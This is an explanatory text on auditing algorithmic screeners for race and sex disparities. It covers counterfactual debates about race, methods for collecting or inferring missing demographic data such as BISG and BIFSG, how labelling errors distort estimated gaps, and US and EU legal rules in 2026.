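The first two matter little in an audit of one screener, which has only the résumé as evidence of an applicant's experience and scores every applicant itself. On the third, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, who argue that people can suffer racial discrimination whatever their actual race, because the wrong is acting on the meanings society attaches to race. A white applicant whom an employer rejects for having a "Black" name surely has a complaint about race.

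Weinberger's proposal in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* fits screening software better than an account based on "perception", which is an awkward word for what software does with text. The proposal concerns the effects of signals, which Suk and Lyu describe as variables that reliably track the attribute. A name can be a signal whether a recruiter or a program processes it.

### Taking race apart

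Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which an experimenter can change. They recommend studies that expose decision-makers to a racial cue and studies that compare members of a single group who differ in one element. In a study of the second kind, an auditor might compare members of B who live in different neighbourhoods but are otherwise similar. Everyone in the comparison belongs to B, so the auditor doesn't have to imagine them as members of A.

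VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) instead ask what would happen if particular mediators were equal across groups. As Madras and colleagues explain, this means reinterpreting an estimated effect of race as the effect of intervening on related variables that can be changed. Suppose a programme placed a random half of group B in the high tier, to match group A. If nothing unrecorded distorts the screener's rates within each tier, the screener would then advance 26% of group B instead of 18%, closing 8 points of the 12-point gap. The arithmetic is the same as for the natural indirect effect, but this claim is easier to defend because an experiment could test it without having to give anyone the tier they would have had as a member of the other group.

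Suk and Lyu apply a similar idea to exam questions. One of their examples is a 1980s SAT mathematics question about basketball, which about 27% more boys than girls answered correctly. Asking how a girl would have done with a typical boy's exposure to sport is clearer than asking how she would have done as a boy, and the test's writers can use the answer to see what to fix. In Suk and Lyu's formal model, however, each component coincides exactly with group membership in the observed data, so the analyst cannot separate the components using the data alone and has to assume which one affects the answer by which route.

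The effect of one element of race is not the effect of race as a whole, and the effects of separate elements do not necessarily add up to the effect of changing them together.

### The constitutive objection

All these proposals assume that an auditor can distinguish race from the things it affects. Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged the counterfactual model of discrimination in 2018. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the challenge to causal graphs. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a graph is a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same.

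They begin with religion. Mass, the sacraments and the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, so an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" wrongly treats being Catholic as a separate thing that causes attendance. In a modular graph, "Catholic" would keep its current meaning even if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead. Philosophers call the relation between Catholicism and these practices constitutive. Similarly, hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which is not water.

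Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex. The usual graph of Berkeley admissions has an arrow from sex to choice of department. They argue that society's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means as a social category, so there is no "sex on its own" whose direct effect remains once the department is fixed.

They accept that an experimenter can tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but never attends Mass, and record what the employer does, but they dispute that this isolates the effect of being Catholic. Their objection therefore applies more to the interpretation of a paired test than to the test itself. An audit changes a few pages and leaves society as it is, so the auditor does not need to know what race would mean in a different society.

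Their 2024 paper is harder for auditors to set aside, because it extends the argument to perceived race. Imagine two case files, one for a Black arrestee and one for a white arrestee, that both give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The files match, but a prosecutor may find the white arrestee's presence there surprising and the Black arrestee's unremarkable. Making the files the same in one respect has made the people different in another. In the usual notation, the effect of perceived race is

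E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)],

where b and w are the perceived races and x is the rest of the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace x with bx in the first term and wx in the second, because the same entry can mean different things in the two files.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study by Gaebler and colleagues (2022), who found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their recorded charges and prior arrests were alike. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. But if police arrest Black people more readily than white people, the same number of prior arrests may reflect different past conduct. Equal charging rates then show fair treatment only if prosecutors ought to treat people with the same arrest record alike, which is a moral claim. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they think race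 is and what fair treatment requires. They do not conclude that testing is pointless.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise the further problem of choosing which imagined world to consider. They discuss Nora, a Latina mortgage applicant who earns $40,000 and would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000. Whether the lender would have approved her if she had not been Latina depends on what she would then have earned. If the lender looks only at income, it would still have rejected her at $40,000 but approved her at $60,000, and neither imagined world is obviously closer to ours.

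Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that counterfactual fairness probably requires treating race as a biological attribute, a view they consider scientifically outdated. Kusner and colleagues had suggested experiments on perceived race as a way round Holland's objection, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of what such a perception contains. They sometimes describe counterfactual fairness as changing race and keeping everything else the same, but the definition also lets income and other effects of race change. Their demand that analysts say what they hold fixed, and why, still applies.

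### Race as a summary of other facts

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may be socially constructed but deny that this rules out causal models. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson card both because the card is crimson and because the card is red. Nobody can change a card from red to blue without changing its shade, so a single graph with "colour" and "shade" as separate causes would violate modularity. Redness still causes the pecking, but colour and shade belong in two models at different levels of detail.

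Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way. The detailed model contains facts such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, and a rule called an alignment maps these facts to a race. Changing a person's race means changing enough of the facts for the alignment to assign a different race. The effect of race is well defined if every way of making that change has the same effect on the outcome, which is called causal consistency. The bird example meets this condition because going from crimson to cyan has the same effect as going from scarlet to turquoise. They also allow an approximate version, in which nearly all the individual effects are close to their average.

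This answers the claim that a constructed category cannot be a cause, and shows that counterfactuals about race do not require the biological view. But people can still disagree about the alignment. "Thin" constructionists base a person's race only on appearance and ancestry, while "thick" constructionists include social facts such as housing and work. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework makes such choices explicit but does not settle them. Consistency could also fail, which an auditor can investigate by trying several cues.

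### A historically Black college on the résumé

Suppose an applicant has a degree from a historically Black college such as Howard University, one of the US institutions founded to educate Black Americans when segregation excluded them from many others. The degree is a qualification, but it also suggests the applicant's race, and on a thick view it may be part of what the applicant's race consists in.

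The approaches above disagree about how to treat the degree. Holland could count attending the college as a cause, since an experimenter could in principle assign places. For Greiner and Rubin, the auditor may hold the degree fixed because it predates the employer's perception, but the degree also helps create that perception. Sen and Wasow could treat the degree as an element to vary. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would deny that two applicants with the same degree differ only in race, because the degree is expected of one and surprising in the other.

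Imagine that an auditor submits many résumés to a second invented screener. The auditor varies only the name and the college, and chooses another college with similar academic standing for comparison. The screener advances these shares:

| Name | Comparison college | Historically Black college |
|---|---|---|
| Read as white | 30% | 25% |
| Read as Black | 27% | 24% |

An auditor who treats the college as a qualification changes only the name, and finds an effect of 3 points with the comparison college and 1 point with the historically Black college. An auditor who treats the college as a cue to race changes it and keeps the name, and finds an effect of 5 points with a name read as white and 3 points with a name read as Black. An auditor who treats both as parts of race changes them together and finds an effect of 6 points. This is less than the sum of the separate effects (3 + 5 = 8), perhaps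 because the second cue adds less once the first has suggested the applicant's race.

The 1-point result is the most likely to mislead. Mossé and colleagues assign each résumé the race most common among the people who could have submitted it. Suppose that 80% of the college's graduates are Black, and that the "white" name belongs to 2 in 1,000 Black graduates and 6 in 1,000 others. The share of its graduates with that name who are Black is

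(0.8 × 2) / (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6) = 57%.

Under this rule, a résumé with that name and that college still counts as Black, so changing the name does not change the applicant's race. An auditor who put the same historically Black college on every résumé to match qualifications could conclude that race hardly matters to a screener that takes 5 points off for the college.

Whether the 5-point drop is justified depends on the job. If graduates of the two colleges perform equally well in it, the college's value as a qualification cannot explain the drop. If their performance differs, the employer may have a defence, though the auditor should check whether a direct measure of skill would predict performance equally well. A women's college raises the same problem for sex.

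The auditor can run this test without settling what race is. Submitting all four versions takes little work, and reporting all four rates lets readers with different views find the comparison they care about. Reporting only one comparison as the effect of race would hide the disagreement.

### What the auditor may write

These arguments affect the wording of an audit's findings more than the choice of experiment. "Race lowers an applicant's chance by 3 points" claims too much for a test that changed only names. Different designs support different sentences:

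| What the auditor did | Sentence the result supports |
|---|---|
| Compared recorded outcomes | "The screener advanced 30% of group A and 18% of group B." |
| Estimated the result of equalising a mediator | "If group B had group A's mix of tiers, the screener would advance 26% of B instead of 18%, provided nothing unrecorded distorts the rates within tiers." |
| Changed the name | "With the comparison college, a name read as Black lowered the rate of advancement by 3 points." |
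| Changed the name and college together | "A name read as Black and a historically Black college together lowered the rate by 6 points." |

An auditor who says a name was "read as Black" needs evidence for that claim. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which names common among Black Americans also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. They count such beliefs as part of perceiving race, while other researchers would try to remove them. The auditor should therefore list the names and report how people in a separate survey interpreted them. Because that survey does not show what a screener infers from a name, it is safest to describe the result as a change in the text and a change in the output.

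To call either result discrimination, the auditor must also say why the employer should have treated the résumés alike. This is easy for the name, because a name has no bearing on how well somebody does the job, but for the college the auditor needs evidence about how its graduates perform.

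## Collecting, linking or inferring the missing attribute

An auditor has to know each applicant's group to report that the screener advanced 30% of group A and 18% of group B. If the employer never recorded this, the auditor can ask the applicants, link the applications to another organisation's records, get group totals from a statistics office, have people label each applicant's perceived race, or infer race from names and addresses. These options are roughly in order of preference if the aim is to learn what applicants would report about themselves. The law and the budget often rule out the first few.

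### Asking people

US mortgage lending shows that asking people for the missing attribute can work on a large scale. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe this as an exception. Lenders generally may not ask for this information for other consumer credit, so auditors usually have no such records for car loans.

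Even where asking is legal, people may decline to answer, and the timing of the question matters because a decision can affect who replies. Suppose the employer surveys applicants after the screener has made its decisions. Half of group A reply, whatever the decision. In group B, 60% of those who advanced reply, but only 30% of those who did not. The replies then include 216 members of B who advanced and 492 who did not, an advancement rate of 30.5%. Group A's rate is 30%, so the 12-point gap does not appear in the survey data.

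The auditor would have little warning, because 51% of the applicants who advanced replied, compared with 45% of the rest. Weighting the replies to correct for that difference still leaves both groups at about 28%. Asking for the attribute on the application form avoids most of the problem, because applicants do not yet know the decision, but the employer then has to keep the answers away from the screener and the recruiters.

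### Linking to another organisation's records

Another organisation may already hold self-reported data on the missing attribute. North Carolina's public voter file, for example, lists voters' names and the race and ethnicity they reported. Xin and colleagues linked 1,851,858 of these voters to car insurance prices. They had no data on individual policies, so they gave each voter the average price for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. An auditor with a company's customer list could match individual customers to the voter file.

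Some applicants will not match because they moved house, changed their name or never registered, and they may differ from those who do match. The auditor knows the screener's decision about every applicant, so they can check for a difference by comparing how often matched and unmatched applicants advanced. If 28% of matched applicants advanced but only 15% of unmatched applicants did, the matched group is a poor guide to all applicants.

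Linking also raises privacy concerns, since a company could learn the race of every customer. Xin and colleagues cite a proposal from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) for data intermediaries, trusted third parties that hold the demographic data. An insurer could send an intermediary its customers' names and prices and get back average prices for each group without seeing anybody's race.

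### Getting group totals from a statistics office

A national statistics office can play the same role using its own records. The auditor sends a list of applicants with the screener's decisions, and the office returns only four numbers: 2,400 of 8,000 for group A and 360 of 2,000 for group B. An audit of DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used aggregate statistics instead of individual records.

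These totals are enough to measure a disparity, but the auditor has to plan any breakdowns in advance. Splitting the gap by qualification tier, for example, requires counts by tier. Offices also restrict repeated requests, because someone who obtained totals for 2,000 people, and then for the same people minus one, could find the omitted person's group by subtraction.

Many offices therefore round or withhold small counts. Rounding to the nearest 10 barely changes the screener's overall figures, but it could turn 6 successes among 20 applicants at one branch into 10, raising the success rate from 30% to 50%.

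Totals for areas are much less useful than totals for applicants. If half the residents of a district belong to B and the screener advances 24% of the applicants from there, the auditor still does not know how many of those who advanced belong to B.

### Labelling perceived race

The auditor can also show people names or photographs and ask what race they perceive. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse studied whether hosts' acceptance rates differ by guests' perceived race, without asking guests for their race.

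Perceived race ranks fairly low in the order of preference because it can differ from what people report about themselves. But if the question is how decision-makers respond to what they see, as Greiner and Rubin proposed, perception is the right thing to measure. Labels based on photographs would not suit an audit of a screener that reads only text, because they would reflect information the screener never received.

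Several people should label each case, and they should see the same material as the decision-maker. Where they disagree, the auditor can record the share who chose each group, to distinguish a guest whom three of five people perceive as Black from one whom all five do.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Inference is often the only option, and it is usually possible because names and addresses are on file. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) began in health research, where medical records often lacked race. It combines two kinds of population statistics using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

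Let r be a person's group, s their surname and g the area where they live. Bayes' rule gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r, s) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′, s),

where the sum runs over all the groups r′. Census surname tables supply P(r | s), the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group. They do not supply P(g | r, s), the share of a group's members with that surname who live in the area. BISG assumes that the surname makes no difference once the group is known, so P(g | r, s) = P(g | r). The formula becomes

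P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′).

Suppose that half of the people with an applicant's surname belong to B. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 members of B, and 1 in every 1,000 members of A. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is

(0.50 × 0.003) / (0.50 × 0.003 + 0.50 × 0.001) = 0.75.

The calculation is easier in odds. The surname gives odds of 1 to 1, and the neighbourhood multiplies them by 3. The resulting odds of 3 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of 0.75.

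The formula uses the share of all B people who live in the neighbourhood, not the share of the neighbourhood's residents who belong to B. The two are easy to confuse. If B makes up 20% of the whole population, it makes up 43% of this neighbourhood. An auditor who used 0.43 and 0.57 in place of 0.003 and 0.001 would get 0.43 instead of 0.75. This mistake counts B's minority status twice, because the surname figure already reflects it.

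Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds the first name, f:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) P(f | r) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(f | r′) P(g | r′).

If the applicant's first name is twice as common in B as in A, the odds rise from 3 to 6, and the probability from 0.75 to 0.86. If the name is half as common, the probability falls to 0.60.

### When the independence assumption fails

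Both methods assume conditional independence, meaning that surname, first name and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same group. Xin and colleagues think this assumption is often implausible. They cite Greengard and Gelman (2023), who point out that relatives may share a surname and live near one another.

In the example, suppose that a large family from group A has the applicant's surname and lives in the neighbourhood. Among members of A with that surname, 3 in 1,000 live there, compared with 1 in 1,000 for A as a whole. The neighbourhood then adds no information about an applicant with this surname, so the correct probability is 0.50.

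First names can violate the assumption too. If wealthier members of B favour certain names and live in neighbourhoods that are mostly A, BIFSG will treat name and address as independent evidence even though they are correlated within B.

The population statistics describe residents, but the auditor is studying applicants. If members of B are half as likely as their neighbours in A to apply for the job, the odds that an applicant belongs to B fall from 3 to 1.5, and the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.60. Missing data can also skew the sample, because an auditor who drops everybody with a rare surname or an incomplete address may drop a larger share of some groups than of others.

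### Assigning a group or keeping the probabilities

The auditor now has a probability for each applicant and can either assign everyone to their most likely group or keep the probabilities. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 0.75 probability of belonging to B, and another 1,000 each have a probability of 0.40. If the probabilities are right, about 1,150 of the 2,000 belong to B. Assigning everyone to their most likely group puts the first 1,000 in B and the rest in A. This undercounts B by about 150 and mislabels about 250 of the first 1,000 applicants and 400 of the second 1,000.

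Adding up the probabilities gives the correct total but does not identify which applicants belong to B. Some analysts instead assign applicants to a group only if their probability is above a cut-off, such as 0.80, and discard the rest, which here would be all 2,000 applicants. Xin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that estimated disparities are highly sensitive to the cut-off.

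Keeping the probabilities is usually better for counting, provided they are calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the people given a probability of 0.75 belong to B. The auditor can check this by asking a random sample of 400 applicants with that probability whether they belong to B. About 300 should say yes, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 280 or above 320. Even with calibrated probabilities, the estimated disparity can be biased if the errors are related to the decisions.

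### How accuracy differs by group

The North Carolina voters reported their own race, so Xin and colleagues could check how well BIFSG identifies it. They gave each voter the most likely label. Overall, 81% of the labels were correct, but accuracy varied widely between groups.

| Group | Voters who reported it | Voters given that label | Labels that were correct | Group members labelled correctly |
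|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 1,307,952 | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 379,681 | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 100,668 | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 26,848 | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 54,639 | 36,709 | 20% | 13% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. 86% of the White labels and 74% of the Black labels were correct, and Xin and colleagues cite these figures when they write that the method classifies White and Black voters with relatively high accuracy. But only 65% of the voters who reported being Black were labelled Black, and about a third were labelled White.

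BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black, so it undercounted Black voters by 12%. Xin and colleagues nevertheless describe the errors between the two groups as comparatively balanced.

The errors also depend on where people live. In a ZIP code with an average racial mix, the method labelled about 541 fewer voters as Black than reported being Black. For every 1,000 Black voters above what the average mix would predict, the number labelled as Black rose by 224 relative to the number who reported being Black. (The paper's formula subtracts in the other direction, but its reported averages match the totals above only if the figures are read this way.) The method therefore tends to miss Black voters in mixed and mostly White areas, and to label too many people as Black in areas with unusually many Black residents. An auditor who relies on these labels will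 mostly be studying Black people who live in areas with many Black residents.

To correct such errors, Greengard and Gelman adjust the probabilities to match known totals, a technique called raking. Argyle and Barber (2024) train a model on neighbourhood data and BISG's output to predict where BISG is wrong. Such a model needs a sample of people whose race the auditor already knows, and that sample should resemble the applicants.

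### Attributes that names and addresses do not reveal

An auditor can infer sex from a first name in much the same way, since most first names are given mainly to one sex. Disability, religion and sexual orientation are much harder to infer. The US census does not ask about religion, and there is no official surname table for any of the three.

An address that is only weakly linked to disability does not help much in inferring it. Suppose that 10% of applicants have a disability, and that disabled applicants are 1.5 times as likely as others to live in a particular neighbourhood. For an applicant who lives there, the odds of having a disability rise from 1:9 to 1:6, which raises the probability from 10% to only about 14%. If the auditor assigned each applicant to the most likely group, nobody would be labelled as disabled. If the auditor used the probabilities instead, nearly everybody would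 have about the same one, and the audit would in effect compare neighbourhoods.

Surnames suggest religion in some countries, but they indicate a family's background better than what a person believes or practises. Guessing sexual orientation from online behaviour or photographs could expose people to harm even when the guess is wrong. For these attributes, the auditor has to ask people, link to records they have agreed to share, or use a paired test.

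### The Ally case

The best-known dispute about BISG began with car loans. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending in the United States, and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million to consumers harmed by discriminatory loan pricing. The borrowers' race was not on file, so the CFPB inferred it with BISG. Similar cases followed against Honda's lending arm, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota Motor Credit.

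Critics doubted that these estimates could justify such large penalties. In 2015 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the CFPB's work "junk science" in the title of a report. In a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, Baines and Courchane tested BISG on mortgages, where borrowers' race was known, and found that it tended to exaggerate disparities.

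That study was prepared for the lenders' trade association, but Zhang (2018) reached the same conclusion with mortgage data. By contrast, Xin and colleagues cite Greenwald and colleagues (2024), who found that inferred race understated disparities in loan approvals compared with race judged from photographs. The critics were right that BISG can exaggerate a disparity, but the evidence does not show that it always does.

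Much of the disagreement depends on what the inference is for. If 1,000 borrowers each have a well-calibrated probability of 0.75 of belonging to B, an investigator can be confident that around 750 of them do. This may be enough to estimate the total harm, but not to decide whom to compensate, because the investigator cannot tell which borrowers belong to B, and paying all 1,000 would include about 250 who do not.

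### US lending rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages and some small-business loans.

A third exception is the self-test, which a lender carries out to check its own compliance. The lender must tell applicants that answering is optional, why it is asking, and that it may not discriminate based on their answers or their refusal to answer. If the lender plans to infer missing answers from applicants' appearance or surnames, it must also disclose that.

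The restriction is on asking applicants their race, and a lender can infer race from names and addresses already on file without asking. But the lender gives up some legal protection by doing so. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the results of a self-test are privileged, so regulators and applicants generally cannot use them to prove a violation of ECOA. To qualify, the test must create information that the lender could not get from its loan files, for instance by surveying applicants or using fictitious applicants. A statistical analysis of existing files does not qualify, which seems to exclude an ordinary BISG study.

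The privilege also requires the lender to take corrective action if a test shows that a violation is more likely than not. It does not apply to lawsuits brought only under a state's fair lending law.

State law matters more now that the CFPB has declared, in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau argues that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The older rule allowed these claims on the basis of congressional reports from the 1970s, in which lawmakers wrote that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA authorises them.

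The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). Civil rights and community groups sued in October to overturn this and other changes to Regulation B (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

The CFPB would be unlikely to bring the Ally case today. Orrick (2026) reports that it has closed every examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact and now concentrates on cases with direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination and "identified victims", neither of which BISG can supply. Lenders that operate in several states have a reason to test because they still face disparate-impact claims there (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*,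 2026).

Auditors will get more data on small-business loans under a CFPB (2026) rule that requires lenders to start collecting it by 1 January 2028. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed prices, reasons for denial, and detailed racial and ethnic subcategories from the required data. An auditor will be able to compare approvals by the owners' race but will have to get prices from the lender.

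### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

Insurance regulators in two states have turned to inference more openly. In 2021 Colorado enacted a law, SB21-169, which forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and requires them to test their systems. A draft regulation from September 2023 set out how life insurers would do this. Each year, an insurer would:

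1. infer applicants' race or ethnicity with BIFSG;
2. test whether approvals and premiums differ by inferred race, after adjusting for policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use;
3. investigate individual data inputs if a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level and exceeds a set size.

In 2026, Xin and colleagues still described this testing framework as a draft. The American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative in June 2024 that would let insurers choose among BIFSG, BISG and other approved methods, and would give them more freedom over which factors to adjust for. It would also test for racial differences that remain after accounting for the model's own output. This test is much narrower, because an insurer whose model gives members of B worse scores would pass if it followed those scores exactly.

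New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting and pricing have disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups, without prescribing a method. Insurers do not have to collect more data for this purpose. They may use data they already have, or infer group membership "using accepted statistical methodologies".

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

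European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover companies that only used those systems, or providers of other systems.

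An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the exception to cover providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An employer that buys a résumé screener can therefore rely on it too. The European Parliament adopted the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). It took effect on 27 July. The provision is now Article 4a, and data protection law otherwise continues to apply, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

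The European Commission wanted to allow such processing whenever it was necessary, but lawmakers restored the requirement that it be "strictly necessary". An auditor would presumably have to explain why a less intrusive method, such as using group totals from a statistics office, would not work. The exception is available now, although the same regulation postponed many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exception lets the auditor process sensitive data, but applicants can still decline to provide it.

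## Estimating a disparity from inferred race or sex

If too few applicants disclose their race or sex, an auditor has to estimate the disparity from inferred groups. Some inferences will be wrong, and the errors can make the disparity look smaller or larger than it is, even when most people are assigned to the right group.

### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose an auditor uses names and addresses to label the screener's 10,000 applicants. The method correctly labels 1,400 of the 2,000 members of B and mislabels the other 600 as A. It also mislabels 600 of the 8,000 members of A as B. The group totals are still correct, and 88% of applicants have the right label.

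If the labelling errors are unrelated to the screener's decisions, mislabelled applicants advance at the same rate as everyone else in their true group. The applicants labelled B then include 1,400 who advance at 18% and 600 who advance at 30%, an average of 21.6%. The applicants labelled A average 29.1%, so the auditor measures a gap of 7.5 points instead of the true 12. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about 5.4 to 9.6 points and miss the true value, because it accounts for chance but not for wrong labels.

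The gap shrinks by a predictable factor:

measured gap = true gap × [P(B | labelled B) − P(B | labelled A)].

In this example, 70% of the applicants labelled B and 7.5% of those labelled A belong to B, so the factor is 0.70 − 0.075 = 0.625. Dividing the 7.5-point gap between the labelled groups by 0.625 gives the true gap of 12 points.

The factor depends on group sizes as well as the error rate. Suppose an auditor infers sex from first names and mislabels 3% of women and 3% of men. If half the applicants are women, a true gap of 12 points is measured as 11.3 points. If 5% are women, it is measured as 7.5 points, because more than a third of the applicants labelled as women are men.

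Now keep the screener's labels the same, but let the errors depend on where people live. The members of B whom the method mistakes for members of A will mostly live in A's neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are nearer the office and home to better-qualified applicants, the screener will favour the very people the method mislabels. Suppose that the mislabelled members of B advance at 30% and the mislabelled members of A at only 15%, while the true rates for the whole groups are still 18% and 30%. The counts are then:

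| Label | True group | Applicants | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 1,400 | 180 |
| B | A | 600 | 90 |
| A | B | 600 | 180 |
| A | A | 7,400 | 2,310 |

Of the applicants labelled B, 13.5% advance, compared with 31.1% of those labelled A, so the measured gap is 17.6 points. Dividing by 0.625 would increase the error, giving 28.2 points. The labels are 88% correct in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from accuracy alone whether an estimate is too low or too high.

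### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues derive the general version of this arithmetic for regressions, which regulators often use to test for disparities. In a regression on group labels alone, the estimate for each group is the average outcome of the people with that label. Let β_k be the average outcome in true group k, let n_kj be the number of members of k whom the method labels j, and let N_j be everybody labelled j. If the errors are unrelated to outcomes within each true group, the outcomes of the people labelled j add up to the sum of n_kj β_k over all the true groups. Their average is therefore

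(Σ n_kj β_k) / N_j.

Each group's estimated average mixes the true averages of several groups, because some people are mislabelled. Many of the mislabelled people usually truly belong to the largest group, so the other groups' estimates shift towards its average.

The North Carolina data described earlier, which link 1,851,858 voters to average car insurance premiums, show how much this matters. Xin and colleagues first compared premiums by the race that voters reported. They then replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported group, and compared those averages by inferred race. This isolates the effect of mixing. Finally, they compared the actual premiums by inferred race. The results are differences from White voters:

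| Group | Reported race | Inferred race | Mixing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 3.421 | 1.712 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 3.323 | 2.524 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.765 | 1.677 |
| Other | 2.533 | 2.928 | 1.330 |

The paper gives no unit for these figures, but the premiums are monthly, so 2.655 presumably means Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher.

The mixture formula reproduces the 1.712. With White voters' average set to zero, people labelled Black average 2.08, because about a quarter of them are not Black. People labelled White average 0.37, mostly because 140,072 of them are Black, so the difference between the two labelled groups is 1.71.

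Mixing therefore hides about a third of the disparity for Black voters, yet the estimate from inferred race is 29% too high. There are too many voters for chance to explain the difference. As described earlier, the method labels too many people as Black in areas with many Black residents. Premiums in those areas are higher even than those Black voters pay elsewhere, so the people labelled Black disproportionately live where premiums are high.

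Statistical controls did not remove the overestimate. After adjusting for age and gender, the estimates for Black voters were 2.550 with reported race and 3.263 with inferred race. Adding each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment lowered them to 1.736 and 2.272, so the estimate with inferred race was still about 30% too high.

This is a demanding test of inferred race, because the premiums are averages that vary only by ZIP code, age and gender. Individual quotes also depend on driving records and credit, so errors related to location might matter less for them. But the study refutes the common assumption that inference errors can only hide a disparity.

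An auditor who wants to correct for mixing needs to know what share of each labelled group was Black. The share was 73.9% among people labelled Black and 10.4% among everyone else, and the difference, 0.635, is the factor for comparing Black voters with all other voters. An auditor might mistakenly take the share of Black voters whom the method found (64.7%) and subtract the share of other voters it wrongly labelled Black (7.0%), which gives 0.577. Dividing the measured gap by 0.577 would give an estimate of 13.2 points when the true gap is 12.

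### Labels or probabilities

Much of the dispute over whether BISG exaggerates disparities is about how analysts use its probabilities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) compare two methods in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. A thresholded estimator assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above a cut-off, and then compares the groups. A weighted estimator counts a person with a 0.75 probability of belonging to group B as three quarters of a member of B and one quarter of a member of group A.

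They explain the errors of the thresholded estimator with two invented lenders. Each lender has 100 applicants from a high-income neighbourhood, of whom 70 belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged group. Each also has 100 applicants from a low-income neighbourhood, where these numbers are reversed. An auditor who knows only the addresses labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood as disadvantaged.

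One lender approves everyone from the high-income neighbourhood and no one from the low-income one. It therefore approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a true gap of 40 points, but the auditor measures 100. The other lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of disadvantaged applicants and 70% of advantaged applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% respectively in the low-income one. Overall, the true gap is 10 points, but the auditor measures 46.

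Differences between neighbourhoods inflate both estimates. Differences within neighbourhoods inflate the second further, but would lower it if the lender favoured the advantaged group there. A thresholded estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which effect is larger. This probably explains why studies of BISG disagree about the direction of its bias.

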